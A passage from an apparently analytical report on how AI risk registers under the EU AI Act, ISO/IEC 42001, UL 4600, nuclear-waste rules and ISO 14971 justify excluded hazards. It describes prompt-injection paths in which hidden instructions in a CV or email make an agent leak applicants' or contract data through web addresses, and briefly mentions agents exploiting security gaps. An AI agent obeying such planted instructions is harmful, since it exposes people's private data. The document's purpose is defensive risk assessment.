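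The draft standard also differs from GovTech's framework on how much risk is acceptable. It defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, not by a company's appetite for risk, which is a better basis for judging harms to job applicants. Providers must set objective criteria, but the draft gives no maximum level of risk, and two providers could still interpret society's values differently.

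### A leak through email and the web

An applicant could send the recruitment agent a CV with hidden instructions to collect other candidates' names and salary expectations, add them to a web address and request the page. The applicant could then read the data in the website's log. As with the GitHub leak, a provider that assessed each tool separately might miss this path.

The harm from the leak falls under Article 9 because it affects the candidates' rights to privacy and data protection. Under the definitions published by iTeh Standards, reading a person's information without consent interferes with that person's privacy even if it causes no other damage. The provider can therefore list the leak without showing that anyone lost money or a job.

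A provider that sells an agent with both tools could hardly claim that this risk was not reasonably foreseeable. Invariant Labs demonstrated the GitHub leak in May 2025, OWASP included it in a public list that December, and OpenAI has described how agents can leak data through web addresses. By the time Article 9 applies to recruitment systems, the GitHub demonstration will be two and a half years old. The Omnibus also includes "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the AI-specific risks that the Act's requirements address.

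The recruitment agent has the same dangerous combination of abilities as the agent in the GitHub case, although the provider might object that GitHub's tools were different and the case did not reveal this exact path. Article 9 requires providers to foresee risks, and a working demonstration is good evidence that a risk exists, even if the provider objects that the GitHub leak was only a demonstration.

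A better objection is that the chosen model resists such attacks, as two models did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. That resistance matters when the provider estimates the likelihood of a leak in step (b), but it doesn't make the leak unforeseeable in step (a), so the row should stay in the register even if its score is low.

The leak can occur during intended use, because the agent is meant to read applicants' emails. The provider might argue instead that an attack by an applicant is a crime, not a "use" of the system, but that would matter only if the leak counted as misuse. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses.

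There must be some limit to what one public case makes foreseeable. Article 9 probably doesn't require a separate row in the register for every path, but it seems reasonable to expect a search for paths of the same type. A new kind of attack that uses an ability nobody had recognised as dangerous might be unforeseeable until someone published it. Courts have not yet decided where the limit is, because the duty does not apply until the end of 2027.

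### Who lists the leak when the deployer adds a tool

The answer is less clear if the software company sells the agent without web access and an employer connects a web tool later. The Act makes the provider responsible for identifying risks under Article 9. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious problems, but it doesn't have to keep its own Article 9 register.

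According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), however, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. Osborne Clarke's text defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

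The table applies these rules to four situations. The third and fourth columns are interpretations, because no official guidance settles them for tools.

| Situation | Provider of the resulting system | Who should list the leak | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent comes with email and web tools | Software company | Software company | The leak can occur in intended use |
| The company invites employers to connect their own tools, and one adds a web tool | Software company | Software company | The company planned for added tools |
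| The instructions forbid extra tools, but an employer adds a web tool that weakens security | Employer | Employer, though the company should have considered it too | The change is probably a substantial modification |
| An employer uses a general mail agent to rank applicants | Employer | Employer | The new purpose makes the system high-risk |

In the second situation, the company can't test every tool that customers might connect, but it can test types of tool. It could assess what happens when someone adds a tool that sends data out, then block such tools or require a person to approve each use. If a company advertises that its agent works with any tool, it should not be able to claim that it foresaw only the tools it supplied.

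In the third situation, the company must still consider what happens when customers ignore the ban in its instructions. Employers like convenient tools, and adding one may take only a few minutes, so this misuse is foreseeable. The company should list the risk and explain it in the instructions, because Article 13 requires information about foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. An employer that makes the substantial modification has to do its own Article 9 assessment, but may not realise that it has this duty.

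The Omnibus makes that assessment easier by requiring the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and to supply technical documentation and access for testing. A provider that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The supplier of the general mail agent could rely on this exception, but the company selling the recruitment agent probably couldn't, because its agent was high-risk from the start.

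The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party whose tools it integrates, such as the supplier of a web tool. The agreement must specify the information and assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that offer free and open-source tools to the public are exempt. This could be a significant gap for agents, because anyone can publish an MCP server under an open-source licence, and this rule would not require them to explain what the server can leak.

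The hardest case falls between the second and third situations, when the company neither invites nor forbids extra tools and it is unclear whether the new one affects the agent's compliance. The employer may assume that it is still only a deployer, while the company doesn't know that the tool exists. Both could leave the leak off their lists in good faith. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, recommends updating both the technical file and the risk management system after a significant change in how a system is deployed. That is sensible, but the company can do it only if the employer reports the change. A contract should therefore require notice before anyone adds a tool and name the person who will repeat the hazard search.

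An employer may also have to record the leak under data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, and automated ranking of applicants may well meet that test. The AI Act's own fundamental rights impact assessment applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain credit and insurance uses. A private employer filling its own vacancies would not normally need one.

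### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The recruitment company probably buys its language model from another developer. Since August 2025, the Act has required such developers to inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. If a model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, including their sources. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk when its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

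The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Signing it is voluntary. Under the Omnibus, developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but following it does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must identify and assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can conclude that its model poses little risk in one of these areas, but it can't use other priorities as a reason to leave the area out. Anthropic, a signatory, left cyberattacks out of its February 2026 risk report by assigning them to other parts of the company, but it could not leave cyber offence out of its assessment under the Code.

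Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They compile candidates using general research, information about their own and similar models, incidents and near misses, and information from the EU's AI Office. They then analyse the nature and sources of each candidate, decide which are systemic risks of the model, and develop scenarios showing how each of those could cause harm. Combining a fixed list with an open search avoids the main weakness of a top ten.

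The Code treats access to tools as a possible source of systemic risk, along with a model's ability to use them. A model that is harmless when it only answers questions may be dangerous when it can run code or control equipment. Developers therefore have to consider how others will connect their models to tools, including tools the developers don't supply. Developers would probably still leave the recruitment leak off their lists, because exposing a few hundred applications would not affect the EU as a whole. They might have to list a weakness that let attackers steal data from thousands of companies through the same model.

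Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends the AI Office a model report. The report must describe how the signatory searched for risks, what it assumed about the model's use in other systems, and the results of its evaluations. It must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The wholesaler should have put a similar condition on its exclusion, so that it applied only "while the tool list of 1 March stands".

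The report does not have to list every rejected candidate with a reason, but signatories must separately keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show the AI Office how they followed the Code. Rejecting a plausible systemic risk should count as a key decision. The AI Office could then check which pathways a company considered and dropped, which METR's published reviews of Anthropic did not cover. The public might not see this information, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

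### Official guidance on agents

The amended Act mentions agents only in a list used to authorise the organisations that check high-risk systems. This list, the new Annex XIV in the Omnibus, has one code for generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model seems to fit both descriptions, although the second excludes anything that already has a code. The annex doesn't list hazards for agents, and it has little effect on recruitment systems, which don't need an outside assessment.

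The Commission's planned guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 may be more useful. The Omnibus added Article 26, on deployers, to the topics they must cover. The guidelines could explain when adding a tool is a substantial modification and what a provider must foresee if it lets customers connect their own tools.

Until then, people can reasonably disagree about how well the Act covers agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues concluded that an audit based on the Act alone would be incomplete. Their conclusion is persuasive if an auditor wants named hazards to check, because Article 9 doesn't mention prompt injection or chains of tools. But a legal duty to find foreseeable risks can cover a hazard the law doesn't name. An auditor could use OWASP's list to show that a hazard missing from the register was already public, and Article 9 to argue that the provider should have included it.

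## ISO/IEC 42001, UL 4600 and nuclear waste rules on justifying an omission

The EU AI Act does not expressly require providers to explain why they rejected a risk. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management, and UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, do make organisations account for what they leave out. So do the US rules for a proposed nuclear waste repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The three differ in what needs an explanation, and the nuclear waste rules have the strictest wording.

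| | ISO/IEC 42001 | UL 4600 | Yucca Mountain rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the organisation must account for | Safeguards it includes or leaves out | Topics that its safety argument must address | Features, events and processes it includes or leaves out |
| Starting list | 38 reference controls | Prompts in four grades | None in the rule itself |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The organisation | The developer, in its safety argument | Regulators |

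### Risk treatment in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The wholesaler could therefore follow it, and pay an outside firm to certify that it does, even though Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover its mail agent.

Under clause 6.1.2, ISO/IEC (2023) require the organisation to identify risks, assess what they could do to the organisation, individuals and societies, and compare the results with its own risk criteria. Clause 6.1.3 then covers treatment, which for the wholesaler would involve these steps:

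1. Choose how to treat each risk, for example by reducing or accepting it.
2. Work out which controls this requires.
3. Compare those controls with Annex A, to verify that no necessary control is missing.
4. Add any controls that the risks require but Annex A lacks.
5. Write a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one.
6. Write a treatment plan, and have management approve both the plan and the remaining risks.

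Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects such as policies, data, event logs and suppliers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the statement must list every control and justify using or omitting it. A team should take the controls from the standard itself, because the Alliance's commentary wrongly assigns third-party relationships to group A.9, which covers the use of AI systems.

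The standard gives two examples of grounds for excluding a control. The risk assessment may show that the control is unnecessary, or outside requirements such as laws may not call for it.

### A weak justification and a strong one

Suppose the wholesaler excludes two neighbouring controls on data.

| Control | Invented justification | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A.7.5: record where data comes from | "Not applicable: we do not train the model." | Weak |
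| A.7.6: set criteria and methods for preparing data | "Excluded for the mail agent. We do not train the model, and the agent reads emails and contracts unaltered. IT checked this on 1 March. Reopen if we start to clean, label or index them." | Strong |

The wholesaler is right that it doesn't train the model, but this has little to do with A.7.5, which covers all data used in an AI system. The agent acts on bank details that arrive by email, so a record of where each set came from could help a clerk spot fraud. In the second entry, the reason matches the subject of the control, and a reviewer can see who checked the reason, when, and what would make it wrong.

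ISO/IEC 42001 requires suitable labelling and version control for the statement as a whole. It does not require each reason to have a date, an owner or a condition for reopening it, so the quality of the reasons depends largely on the organisation and its auditor.

### Hazards that the statement cannot reveal

Even a well-reasoned statement would not reveal that the wholesaler had overlooked the leak through web addresses, because the team chooses controls only for the risks it has identified. Comparing its choices with Annex A might not help either. None of the 38 controls there mentions prompt injection or limits where an agent can send data, so the wholesaler could apply them all and still run an agent that leaks contract prices.

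A note in the standard says that the statement must reflect "all identified risks", so it need not cover risks that nobody identified. A team may also leave out a control that its assessment shows to be unnecessary, so an incomplete assessment can supply the reason for leaving a control out.

Annex A could still remind someone of the leak. Control A.4.4 requires the organisation to document its tools, and a person who writes down "web tool" may ask what the tool sends. Annex B, which advises on applying the controls, suggests data flow diagrams for this kind of documentation. A diagram would be more likely to expose the leak, but organisations don't have to justify ignoring this advice, so a team can skip the diagram without leaving any record.

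The standard also requires a separate impact assessment, which covers foreseeable misuse and harm to people outside the organisation. Its results feed into the risk assessment. This gives the wholesaler another chance to find the leak, because someone has to ask how the agent could harm suppliers.

A leak through web addresses could also be missing from both the AI team's risk register and the security team's. In the introduction to the standard's final draft, ISO/IEC (2023) expected organisations to focus on features unique to AI. Website logs are much older than AI agents, so the AI team may leave them to the security team, which may not know that an agent chooses the addresses. Annex D of the published standard advises organisations to consider the system as a whole, including its ordinary software.

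A certified company's decisions illustrate the difference between justifying controls and justifying risks. Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes StackAware, which advises others on AI risk. Schellman certified StackAware and wrote the account with it, so this is not an independent evaluation. Because StackAware applied every Annex A control, it had no exclusions to justify.

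StackAware's reasons for its decisions on individual risks are more informative. It knew that one OpenAI customer's data could leak to another, because this had happened in 2023. It accepted the risk because it valued OpenAI's products and lacked the bargaining power to get a separate system. This reason is candid, and StackAware would know to reconsider if OpenAI began offering separate systems to small customers. StackAware also said it had avoided the risk of model collapse, in which training on AI-generated text degrades a model, because it doesn't train GPT-4. It accepted the remaining risk that OpenAI might train the model on such text.

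Outsiders may not see such reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to make the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". SAP, the German software company, has a public page for its statement of applicability, which compares its controls with Annex A, but the page gives no reasons for individual controls.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes "are proposed or occur". This wording should cover a supplier that alters a tool without warning, as the makers of postmark-mcp did, if someone notices the change. The clause on impact assessments mentions only changes that "are proposed to occur", so on a literal reading an unannounced update would not trigger a new impact assessment.

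### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds

ISO/IEC 23894 offers more help with finding risks, but it is only guidance. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, lists eleven objectives that AI might affect, such as privacy, fairness and security. It also lists seven sources of risk, such as the level of automation and the complexity of the environment.

A team could combine the two lists into a grid of 77 questions. Pairing security with the complexity of the environment, for instance, might lead the wholesaler to ask who can supply text that its agent reads. But the questions are broad, and none of the seven sources specifically concerns tools. An assessor who had never heard of a leak through a web address could fill in the whole grid without thinking of one.

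ISO/IEC (2023) also recommend talking to varied groups inside and outside the organisation, because they may know of risks in how the organisation collects and uses data. They advise organisations to watch for previously unknown risks and follow new AI research. These are sensible ways to find more risks, but the guidance adds nothing specific to AI on the principle that risk management should be "structured and comprehensive".

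The most useful advice on omissions in ISO/IEC 23894 concerns what an organisation can't observe. For example, contracts or intellectual property rights may prevent a developer from tracking how customers use its system. The standard advises the developer to record these restrictions in its risk management process and update them when circumstances change. A register would then include the limits of the search for hazards as well as the hazards found. Anthropic could use such an entry for its customers' agents.

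### Prompts and safety cases in UL 4600

ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations a list of safeguards to compare with their own. UL 4600, from the standards organisation UL, instead contains long lists of things to consider. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard addresses whether products can operate safely without human intervention. It covers small drones and vehicles for mining and farming, among other products.

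The developer of such a product must write a safety case, which UL 4600 ties to "a given application in a given environment" (*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). The developer must also keep a hazard log, but ANSI notes that the developer can use any reasonable method to list the hazards. A team could therefore use STPA, FMEA or both. UL 4600 provides "assessment criteria to determine the acceptability of a safety case" (clause 1.2.3, quoted in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, 2025).

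According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of prompts graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. A panel of 31 experts approved the standard. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said that nobody could design a vehicle from UL 4600 alone, but that it forces developers to structure their safety argument.

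UL did not write these prompts for language models that answer email. The following table applies the four grades to an invented list of prompts and gives arguments the wholesaler might make for setting some of them aside.

| Grade | Invented prompt | Possible argument for setting it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Keep a log of identified hazards | None, because reviewers need the log to check everything else |
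| Required | Consider text from outsiders | Software outside the model blocks every file that staff did not write |
| Highly recommended | Add up the risks of the whole system | Nobody has usable frequencies, so the firm caps each payment instead |
| Recommended | Interview users after three months | The agent will run for only two weeks |

The mail agent's developer could not use the argument against the "required" prompt, because suppliers write the emails the agent reads. For a prompt of any grade, "not applicable" on its own would be weak justification, because a safety case has to be compelling and based on evidence. A developer should show why the prompt is irrelevant to the product and its surroundings.

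A standard's list of prompts still covers only what its writers thought of. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes UL 4600's extensive lists as a way to encourage thorough consideration of exceptional operating conditions. Experts listing hazards for cars can draw on long experience of roads and weather, but an AI agent may encounter anything that anyone writes to it, and attackers look for text that nobody anticipated.

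Prompt 6.1.1.3.a highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole product, because many acceptable risks can have an unacceptable total. The total also offers a way to think about hazards missing from the log. Suppose the wholesaler tolerates a 2% chance each year of losing more than $50,000 through its agent, and the hazards in its log add up to 1.2%. That leaves 0.8 percentage points for all the hazards it missed. The wholesaler can't assume that those hazards fit within this margin, but it might support that claim with a second team's independent analysis, a record of near misses and a limit on payments, which would reduce the loss whatever caused it.

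The standard also leaves the developer to define what "safe" means in the safety case, so two developers could address the same prompts thoroughly and still accept very different levels of risk.

### Features, events and processes at Yucca Mountain

The US Department of Energy has much less freedom at Yucca Mountain. To show that the repository would be safe, it must model what would happen to the waste over 10,000 years and estimate how much radiation would reach people. No model can include everything, so the department has to choose which features (such as a fault in the rock), events (such as an earthquake) and processes (such as corrosion) to represent.

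The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 63.114, as published by FindLaw, requires the department to provide the "technical basis for either inclusion or exclusion" of specific features, events and processes. The same duty covers how engineered barriers, such as waste containers, may deteriorate. Justifying inclusions as well as exclusions is important because some processes make the results look better. For example, if the model included, without good evidence, a process by which rock traps most of the escaping waste, it would underestimate the danger.

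The department can exclude an event for being too unlikely. An earlier version of the rule, in *NRC Requirements for Performance Assessment*, limited the analysis to events with at least one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, an average of about one in 100 million per year. The current version refers to a separate section for the limits.

The rule requires a detailed evaluation of something more likely only if omitting it would significantly change the size or timing of people's exposure to radiation, or of releases into the environment. The related federal standard, 40 CFR 197.36, as published by J. J. Keller, likewise does not require the department to evaluate more likely events that would not significantly change the results in the first 10,000 years. The examples below are invented and use the earlier cut-off.

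| Event or process | Chance over 10,000 years | Effect on the result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large meteorite hits the site | 1 in 1 million | Very large | Exclude because of low probability |
| A small earthquake shakes the tunnels | Almost certain | No significant change | Exclude because of low effect |
| Containers corrode faster than expected | 1 in 10 | Exposure doubles | Evaluate in detail |

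GovTech's threshold can also remove a risk for either low likelihood or low impact, but it is applied to each risk's scores separately. The nuclear test depends on how an omission would affect the result for the whole repository. Corrosion harms nobody by itself, but it belongs in the model because it lets other processes carry the waste away.

The probabilities of excluded events can add up. If an assessor excluded 1,000 independent events, each with a probability just below one in 10,000, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 9.5%. An assessor could also split one plausible earthquake into many narrowly defined ones until each fell below the cut-off. Reviewers should therefore check the combined probability of the excluded events and how the assessor defined them.

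### Applying the omission test to an agent

The nuclear cut-off would be almost useless for the wholesaler because nobody knows how often a fraudster will email its agent, and attackers change their methods when one fails. Testing wouldn't quickly provide the missing number either. By the rule of thumb for uneventful tasks, the wholesaler would need about 30,000 of them to suggest a failure rate below one in 10,000. At 100 tasks a day, that would take 300 days, and a new tool could make the earlier results irrelevant.

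The test of whether an omission changes the result is easier to adapt because it can work without probabilities. The team draws a diagram of the agent's tools and data and lists the paths that lead to serious harm. It then removes one item from the diagram. If a path disappears, that item needs a full assessment.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent keeps notes between tasks and has a currency converter that uses a fixed table of exchange rates. The notes have to stay in the analysis because removing them would also remove the path by which instructions in Monday's email could affect a contract on Thursday. The converter can be left out because no path to serious harm depends on it. The exclusion could read: "The currency converter is left out of the path analysis because it uses a fixed table and has no network access. IT checked this on 1 March. This exclusion should be reopened if the rates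 come from a website."

The test would catch combinations of risks that GovTech's threshold can miss, but not a path the team left out of its drawing. The team would also need a separate check for wrong answers, since a currency converter with outdated rates could cause an incorrect payment without creating a new path.

The duty to justify inclusions is worth adopting too. A team that rates prompt injection as unlikely because its model usually resists attacks has included that resistance in its analysis as a safeguard. It should name the model and record how many attacks it tried and what happened. The NRC also requires the Energy Department to consider alternative models that fit the available data. For an agent, the team could work out the consequences twice, once assuming the model ignores hidden instructions and once assuming it obeys them. A hazard that disappears only under the first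 assumption should stay in the register.

An agent's tools change faster than the geology of a nuclear waste repository, but software could monitor some of the conditions for reopening an exclusion. For example, it could compare the agent's current tools with those listed in the record and alert the owner of any exclusion that depends on a changed tool.

### NIST guidance and certification for agents

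On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should carry out a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their security settings. A Russian news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), adds that organisations should keep an inventory of assets and risks and document their decisions and any remaining risks.

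Neither account mentions a duty to explain why an organisation ruled out a hazard. The practices are also voluntary, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes.

A company that used the document's central definition to build a register could omit hazards. A "control incident" involves significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breach its operator's limits. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed it, so the wholesaler's payment fraud would not count. This distinction makes sense for studying agents that depart from their instructions on their own, but a business needs to record both kinds of hazard. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving the victims of such agents exposed.

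The agencies also define near misses as events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Comparing near misses with the register would be a good test of its coverage. For instance, if a firewall blocked an agent's attempt to reach an outside server, the team could check whether any row described such an attempt.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to adapt its main incident-response guide and write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. The plans follow a May workshop with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says the workshop report stresses detailed records of deployed models, agents, identities and dependencies on other companies. Such records would also help a team find exclusions that a change has made invalid.

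For now, a customer can ask a supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its statement of applicability. The certificate covers the supplier's system for managing AI, not the safety of a particular agent. The supplier chooses the scope of that system and may exclude controls for some agents but not others, so the customer should check that the statement covers the agent it plans to buy. The customer should also ask separately which hazards the supplier considered and rejected.

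## Medical devices and the ISO 14971 risk file

An AI agent that helps doctors prescribe medicines may be a medical device. Device manufacturers keep a risk management file, which traces each identified hazard through analysis, evaluation and control to the risk that remains. *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO, 2019), or ISO 14971, sets out how to build this file. It applies to software and covers data security as well as older concerns such as electricity and radiation.

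A hypothetical clinical agent has three tools, which let it read patients' records, search the web for treatment guidelines and draft medication orders. A doctor must sign each order before it takes effect.

### From intended use to hazards

The manufacturer first documents the agent's intended use, including the patients, users and setting. It also documents reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a tired doctor signing drafts without reading them.

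ISO's separate guidance is ISO/TR 24971, which India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023). The guidance describes a single-use device with a warning against reuse. Tests showed that users would understand the warning but that some would probably ignore it, so the manufacturer still had to analyse the risk of reuse. By the same reasoning, the clinical agent's risk file would still have to cover a tired doctor who does not check a draft, even if the instructions say to "check every draft".

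Next, the manufacturer identifies characteristics that could affect safety and sets limits for them where appropriate. For the clinical agent, these might include the websites it can search, the maximum age of a guideline and the medicines it may order.

The manufacturer then lists known and foreseeable hazards in normal and fault conditions. A defibrillator's shock, for example, is a hazard even when the device works as designed.

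Finally, the manufacturer considers the foreseeable sequences or combinations of events that could turn each hazard into a hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to it. For example, high voltage inside a machine is a hazard, and it becomes a hazardous situation when someone can touch the live wire.

### Why sequences suit chains of tools

ISO/TR 24971 illustrates this with an insulated wire under a device's cover. The insulation cracks, the damaged part falls off, a user switches the device on, and the user removes the cover. The guidance gives the first event a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.1. If the events are independent, the probability of the hazardous situation is

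*P*₁ = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

The user might not touch the wire, so the guidance multiplies *P*₁ by *P*₂, the probability that the situation leads to a particular harm. For death, *P*₂ is 0.001, so the overall probability is one in 100 million.

None of the four events hurts anyone by itself. A row that said only "electricity", though correct, would not help an engineer decide whether to strengthen the insulation or lock the cover. An indirect tool-mediated path, such as the GitHub leak, is also a sequence of events that are harmless individually. If the register has a field for the sequence, the team can record such a path and see each point where a control could interrupt it.

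However, the format does not provide a way to find the sequences of events. ISO 14971 recommends systematic techniques for this and warns that one technique is often not enough. It suggests working backwards from the harm, as STPA does, but does not treat this as thorough on its own. The Bureau of Indian Standards notes that FMEA generally covers one fault at a time.

### From an outdated web page to a wrong dose

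The following invented sequence needs no attacker and no broken tool:

1. A medical society halves its recommended dose of an antibiotic for patients with weak kidneys but leaves the old page online.
2. The agent reads the record of a patient with weak kidneys and searches for the right dose.
3. The search returns the old page, and the agent does not notice its date.
4. The agent drafts an order for 500 mg twice a day instead of 250 mg.
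5. The hospital's ordering system accepts the draft because 1,000 mg a day is within its general limit for adults.
6. The doctor sees the society's name beside the dose and signs.

A register with one row per tool might miss this. The record tool returned the correct record, the search tool returned a real page, and the drafting tool cannot give anyone medicine.

These checks are not independent, so multiplying their separate miss rates understates the probability. Suppose the search returns the old page once in 100 times, and the agent, the ordering system and the doctor each miss the problem one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one in 100,000, as in the wire example. But the ordering system accepts every dose within its general limit, so it will never catch this one, and a doctor who trusts the society might sign half the time. The probability is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.0005,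 or 50 times higher.

A new manufacturer would not have reliable figures for any of these steps. ISO/TR 24971 lists software failures and poorly understood new hazards among the risks whose probability is hard to estimate. If the manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, it has to evaluate the risk on severity alone. So a risk can't be dropped for lack of past cases, as it could be under GovTech's relevance threshold.

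The manufacturer might write this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 14 |
| Product | Clinical agent, version 2.3, with the tool list of 1 March |
| Intended use | Drafts medicine orders for adult inpatients; a doctor signs each order |
| Hazard | Incorrect dose information |
| Sequence of events | An outdated guideline stays online; the search returns it; the agent uses its dose; the ordering system checks only the general adult limit; the doctor signs |
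| Hazardous situation | A patient with weak kidneys has an active order for twice the recommended dose |
| Harm | The drug builds up and causes lasting kidney damage |
| Severity | Critical |
| Probability | Not estimated; evaluated on severity alone |
| Control 1: safer design | The agent searches only a collection of current guidelines that the hospital's pharmacists maintain |
| Control 2: protective measure | The ordering system calculates a limit from the patient's latest kidney test and blocks higher doses |
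| Control 3: information | The draft shows the guideline's date beside the dose |
| Test of the controls | Testers add outdated pages to a copy of the collection and check that no excessive dose reaches a doctor |
| Remaining risk | A current guideline may be wrong, or a kidney test may be out of date |
| Owner | Manufacturer's head of clinical safety |
| Reopen if | The model, tools, guideline collection or patient group changes, or anyone reports a wrong dose |

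The controls follow the order of priority in ISO 14971. Safer design comes first because it is likely to keep working, whereas protective measures can fail and people may ignore safety information. The manufacturer must verify that each control is in place and that it works.

It must also check whether the controls create new hazards. If the pharmacists' collection has no page on a rare medicine, the agent might instead use a dose its model learned in training. This hazard needs another row and a control that stops the agent from drafting an order without a current guideline.

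Row 14 can include other sequences that lead to the same hazardous situation. An attacker could plant a false guideline, or the agent could read an old kidney test and choose the wrong dose from a current page. Grouping sequences keeps the file manageable, but each one needs its own check against the controls, because the pharmacists' collection would stop the false guideline but not the old test.

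The manufacturer also has to decide whether the hazardous situation begins with the draft or with the signed order. ISO allows either choice. The doctor's check affects the chance that the situation leads to harm if it begins with the draft, and the chance that the situation arises at all if it begins with the signed order. Counting the check in both places would understate the risk.

### The question list and "not applicable"

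Annex A of ISO/TR 24971 has 37 main questions to help manufacturers find characteristics that affect safety. Many concern physical devices, such as whether the device is sterile or delivers energy. Questions A.2.36 and A.2.37 apply to the clinical agent. The first is whether the device has some autonomy, and whether users would know when to intervene and be able to stop it. The second is whether anyone uses its output to decide on clinical action.

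Under the guidance, manufacturers should not use the list as a checklist. They should add questions that suit their device, skip irrelevant ones and consider how the questions relate to each other. This discourages box-ticking, but the risk file won't show that a question was skipped unless the manufacturer chooses to record it.

A recorded "not applicable" should therefore identify the question and the edition of the guidance. Like the wholesaler's strong justification under ISO/IEC 42001, it should also give a relevant reason, who checked it and when, and what would reopen it. This adds little work, because ISO 14971 already requires a record of the risk analysis's scope, its date and the names of the people who carried it out. The reason needs more care, as these invented answers show.

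| Question, shortened | Hasty answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A.2.2 Is the device an implant? | Not applicable | Not applicable: the product is software on the hospital's servers |
| A.2.6 Does it deliver substances to the patient? | Not applicable: it is software | It delivers nothing itself, but its drafts determine doses. See A.2.37 and row 14 |
| A.2.22 Does it have a limited shelf life? | Not applicable: software does not decay | The program does not decay, but the guidelines it reads go out of date. See row 14 |

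One line is enough to answer the first question because no likely update would turn the software into an implant. Like the wholesaler's "no upload tool", the hasty answers to the other two questions are true of the product but leave out what happens further along the chain.

The EU Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, does require manufacturers to give reasons for exclusions, but at the broader level of whole requirements. Annex I contains 23 general safety and performance requirements, and under Annex II the manufacturer must identify in its technical documentation which of them apply to the device and explain why the others do not. The maker of the clinical agent could explain that the requirement on infection does not apply because the product is software and has no physical contact with anyone. It would have more trouble excluding the requirements on software and on devices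 that work with other products.

This duty covers requirements rather than individual hazards, so it would not reveal an overlooked hazard such as the outdated guideline. ISO/IEC 42001's statement of applicability has the same limitation. But Annex I also requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards, and no manufacturer can call that requirement inapplicable. The Regulation places software that informs treatment decisions in at least class IIa, above the lowest risk class, so an independent organisation called a notified body would also review the clinical agent's documentation before sale.

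### What the completeness review checks

Clause 7.6 of ISO 14971, "Completeness of risk control", requires the manufacturer to check that it has considered the risks from "all identified hazardous situations" and finished all its control activities. ISO/TR 24971 suggests keeping a list of hazards, hazardous situations and risks, and going through it.

This check would have caught the gap in GovTech's Researcher example, where the assessment had no score for a risk already identified in the register. A manufacturer that judges a risk acceptable can skip further controls, but the risk stays in the file and within the review as a residual risk, so later readers can challenge the judgement.

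But suppose the clinical agent has 50 hazardous situations and the manufacturer has identified 40. The review is complete once the manufacturer has dealt with those 40, and it would look the same if there were only 40.

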